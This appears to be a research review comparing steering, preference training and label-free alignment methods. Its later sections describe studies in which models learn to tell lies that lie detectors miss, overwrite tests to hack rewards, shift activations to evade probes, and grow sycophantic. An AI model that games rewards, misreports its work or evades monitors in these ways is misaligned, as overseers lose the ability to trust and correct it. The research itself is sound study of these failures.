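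Part of that obstacle is statistical. Suppose a harmless vector flips 5% of answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The standard error of the change in accuracy is then $\sqrt{0.05/1500}$, or about 0.6 points, so the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1 point below the measured change. The vector would therefore fail a 1-point budget roughly half the time despite being harmless. Raj acknowledges that statistical uncertainty may explain some of the failures.

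Steering at the settings chosen with a 3-point budget still lowered accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems by 10.2 points on average. This average is more informative than any single result, because each test had only 64 questions and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. Steering also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, and the effect grew as the steering got stronger.

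The effect on multiple-choice answers didn't always carry over to free text. On a scale from 0 to 4, sycophancy in written answers fell from 2.29 to 1.35 when Raj steered against it and rose to 2.77 when he steered towards it. Hallucination rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether he steered towards or against it, so a developer who relied on the multiple-choice results and used the vector to reduce hallucination could have made it worse.

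### Results by study

The winners depend on the behaviour, the measure of damage and the methods that each study included.

| Study | Models | Steering compared with | Winner | Not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues (AxBench) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Prompts, supervised fine-tuning, LoRA | Prompts | DPO; effects on knowledge or safety |
| Yang and colleagues (SteerScope) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Prompts, supervised fine-tuning, LoRA | No steering method beat prompts on the trade-off | Models fine-tuned with DPO |
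| Heyman and Vandeputte | Seven models with 2 to 9 billion parameters | Prompts; on AxBench also fine-tuning | A-PSR on personas and AxBench; prompts on most format tests | Effects on knowledge or mathematics |
| Bas and Novak | Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts | Prompts for characters and public figures; steering narrowly for traits | Steering in larger models |
| Nie and colleagues | Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts; side effects of DPO and steering |
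| Banayeeanzade and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B | Prompts, supervised fine-tuning, DPO | Prompts overall | Broad preference training |
| Raj | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B | Random and shuffled directions | Learned directions | Prompts and fine-tuning |

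## Whether training without preference labels is harder to game

Some researchers expect models to exploit preference labels, so they want to avoid the labels even if the alternatives are no stronger. Clark argues that once people rate a model's outputs, training rewards whatever earns approval, regardless of the computation behind it. When the model becomes more capable than its raters, they can no longer tell an aligned answer from a deceptive one, so training favours looking aligned over being aligned. If the objective never refers to human judgement, the model can't game it by pleasing people, but it can still satisfy the objective in unintended ways.

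### Optimising a flawed reward

A reward model only approximates what people want, and its errors matter more as training optimises harder for its scores. Leo Gao and colleagues found that the gap between the reward model's score and the true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in RLHF, in DPO and when developers pick the highest-scoring of several answers. Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the growth of the gap, but each round helps less than the last.

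Overoptimisation can result from a trivial error in the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case to a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper proposes keeping the preference data but also giving the reward model the activations of the model being trained, which differed between overoptimised and normal answers.

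Optimising a proxy reward can still greatly reduce accuracy, wherever the proxy comes from. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose during reinforcement learning while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

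An imperfect reward doesn't always do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it causes no systematic decline. Harm depends on whether the errors favour particular kinds of answer, so critics of preference labels need to show that raters make such errors.

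### Sycophancy before and after preference training

Agreement with the user is one such error. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training makes it more common. The best model under the RLHF objective multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales, as in the derivation of DPO. If a share $q$ of the starting model's answers endorse a user's false belief, the share after training is

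$$q' = \frac{q\,m_1}{q\,m_1 + (1-q)\,m_0}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over answers that agree with the user, and $m_0$ is the average over answers that correct the user. Sycophancy rises exactly when $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. For example, suppose 30% of the original answers agree with the user and the reward model gives each of them one point more than any correction. With $\beta = 1$, the share of answers that agree rises to 54%. With $\beta = 0.5$, which lets the model move further from its starting point, it rises to 76%.

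Shapira and colleagues then checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They used questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger sample made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the rest. Preference training can therefore increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on what the labels favour.

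Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering.

But preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families. Every base model already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and shifted further when the suggestion came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. Base models were much less likely to drop a correct answer because the user objected, but this was already common after supervised fine-tuning. DPO then reduced it in Tülu 3, but it kept increasing in OLMo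 2.

Preference training can also make a model more sycophantic when no rater chose the labels. Olmo 3's DPO data includes pairs in which the response from the larger of two models is automatically marked as preferred. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, training on those pairs alone raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement from 12% to 35%, while training with the labels swapped lowered it to 0.6%. The larger model that supplied responses was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one, and training apparently passed on this difference, although the researchers found no overt examples of sycophancy in the data.

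These findings support the claim that preference labels can teach a model to please people, but they give less support to the idea that removing the raters would prevent this. A self-supervised method that draws on a base model's own judgements could inherit that model's deference to professors, and a method that trains on another model's answers could inherit the other model's sycophancy.

### Contrast-consistent search and features other than truth

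Contrast-consistent search shows how an objective can avoid ratings altogether and still miss its target. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). They record a model's activations on a statement and on its negation, then train a small probe that turns each activation into a probability of being true. Nobody labels the statements. If the probe gives the statement probability $p^+$ and the negation $p^-$, the loss is

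$$\mathcal{L} = \big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything.

If the probe assigns 0.9 to "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and 0.2 to its negation, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, for a total loss of 0.05. Assigning 0.5 to both gives a consistency term of 0 and a confidence term of 0.25. The loss is zero whether the probe assigns 1 and 0 or 0 and 1, so it doesn't determine which end of the probe means "true".

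The more serious problem is that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking the truth. Suppose every prompt also mentions the opinion of a character called Alice, who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia. A probe that tracks Alice's opinion gives "Sydney is the capital of Australia" a probability of 1 and its negation 0, while a probe that tracks the truth gives the reverse, and both have a loss of zero. The same is true for any feature $h$ of a question that is always 0 or 1. If the probe gives $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$, the consistency term is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = 0$, and the confidence term is zero because either $h$ or $1-h$ is zero.

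In *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that arbitrary features, not just knowledge, can satisfy the consistency conditions used by contrast-consistent search, an unsupervised method for finding what a model knows. They also found that when the prompts included a character's opinion, the method could recover that opinion instead of the truth.

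The probe is linear, so it can only find features that the activations already represent in a simple form. This helps when truth is the most prominent of these features, as it sometimes will be, but the loss doesn't test whether it is. It wasn't for the political statements described earlier, where labels followed partisan leaning better than accuracy.

Only the probe learns here, so the language model isn't gaming anything. When the model itself learns, training can push it towards unintended solutions that the objective permits. While developing AntiPaSTO, Clark found that models could meet the loss by pushing the honest and dishonest representations far apart along dimensions they weren't using, which improved the score without usefully changing behaviour. This failure involved no human ratings, and several standard penalties didn't prevent it. Limiting changes to the next-token distribution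 did, and in Clark's ablations, removing that limit cut Steering F1 from 21.4 to 5.2.

### Lie detectors in preference training

Researchers have also tested what happens when a measure of a model's internal state affects its training. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a lie detector on activations from the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and used it to help label about 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Simulated raters valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie the detector caught at −1, and a lie it missed at 2. A model trained on these labels could therefore do well by being honest or by telling lies the detector would miss.

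How often the trained model deceived depended heavily on the share of lies the detector caught. Cundy and Gleave first used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained model's answers were deceptive 8% of the time when the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time when it caught 57%.

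If a detector catches 65% of lies, a randomly chosen lie gets an average reward of 0.35 × 2 − 0.65 × 1 = 0.05, compared with 1 for the truth. Yet GRPO models trained with detectors of that quality lied in over 85% of their answers, and their lies nearly always went undetected, evidently because the models had learned which lies the detectors missed.

With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, raising the KL penalty brought deception close to zero, because it kept the model near an honest starting point. DPO also produced much less deception, below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave argue that because DPO never scores the model's own answers, the model has little chance to discover what fools the detector.

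This study used one dataset and simulated labellers. Its detector read the activations of the original model, not the model being trained, so the trained model could evade it only by writing different text. The study therefore couldn't show whether a model would also learn to change its own activations.

### Probes as a penalty in reinforcement learning

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests, and penalised it when a monitor flagged an answer. One monitor was a probe on Qwen3-4B's activations, and another was a language model that judged the text. In most runs, Qwen3-4B still learned to exploit the loophole.

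When the model was trained against the probe, it began with hacks that the probe already tended to miss. Its activations shifted to lower the probe's score only after hacking had become common. Ordinary reinforcement learning was enough to cause this shift, even though the probe supplied only a penalty and no gradient.

High accuracy before training offered little protection. Wong and colleagues compared the real monitors with simulated ones that erred at random. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed hacking at least as well as real monitors with equal or higher accuracy. Random errors have no pattern for the model to learn, so it can't find a kind of hack that reliably passes.

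The design of the probe also matters, but the evidence is mixed. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) summarises earlier work by Gupta and Jenner, who found that models could learn to evade simple linear probes but attention-based and max-pooling probes resisted evasion. Wong and colleagues used a similar attention-based probe, but their models evaded it.

They found several ways to reduce the problem:

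- A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs stopped hacking completely when they repeated those same runs. In new runs it still suppressed most hacking, but the activations shifted to lower its score by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- Discarding flagged answers instead of penalising them prevented the shift in activations, although the model still found hacks that the probe missed.
- Heavier penalties suppressed hacking better, but at the highest setting 40% of runs degenerated into giving only wrong answers.
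- Adding easier problems, which gave the model more reward for honest solutions, cut the share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%.

Combining such changes brought sycophancy in a medical chat task down to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In a biography-writing task, where the hack was to invent facts, the improved probe reduced hacking by only 9 percentage points despite its access to the model's internals, while an improved judge that read the text eliminated nearly all the hacking.

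These experiments all used small models and known loopholes. A larger model might find subtler ways around a probe, but its representations might also be easier to probe accurately. A model can still learn to game an internal measure, as it can a rater's judgement.

### Combining methods that fail in different ways

Advocates of self-supervised training can argue that it is useful even if its objectives can be gamed. If preference training and an internal method have different weaknesses, a developer who uses both should catch more problems than one who uses either alone.

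How much this helps depends on whether the two methods fail on the same cases. Suppose each misses a share $p$ of deceptive models, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

$$p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

If two methods each miss 10% of cases and their failures are independent, both miss only 1% of cases. If their failures have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5%. If the correlation is 1, they miss the same 10%, so the second method adds nothing.

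The two checks' failures are probably somewhat correlated. A rater who shares a common misconception will reward it, and a model pretrained on human text may represent the same misconception as true. Training can also make the checks fail together even if their failures start out independent. If a bad answer has a 1% chance of passing both checks, a model that samples 100 different bad answers has a 63% chance of producing at least one that passes. Reinforcement learning then makes similar answers more common.

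Wong and colleagues measured how far language-model judges share weaknesses. After Qwen3-4B had learned to evade one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34%. A second judge would therefore have given much less protection than one whose errors were independent. However, all four judges used the same prompt, and Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better prompts might not share these weaknesses.

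A reward model and an internal probe differ more than two language-model judges do, so their failures may overlap less. To test this, researchers could train models against a reward model, collect the deceptive answers that it scores highly, and count how many the probe also misses. They would then need to repeat the count after training against both, because the overlap could grow during that training.

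A developer can avoid some of this pressure by keeping the internal method out of training and using it only to audit the finished model. Cundy and Gleave likewise recommend a separate monitor that plays no part in labelling. Clark's proposal to use AntiPaSTO as a debugging tool fits this approach. But if the developer keeps training new models until one passes the audit, the process will still select for models that happen to pass.
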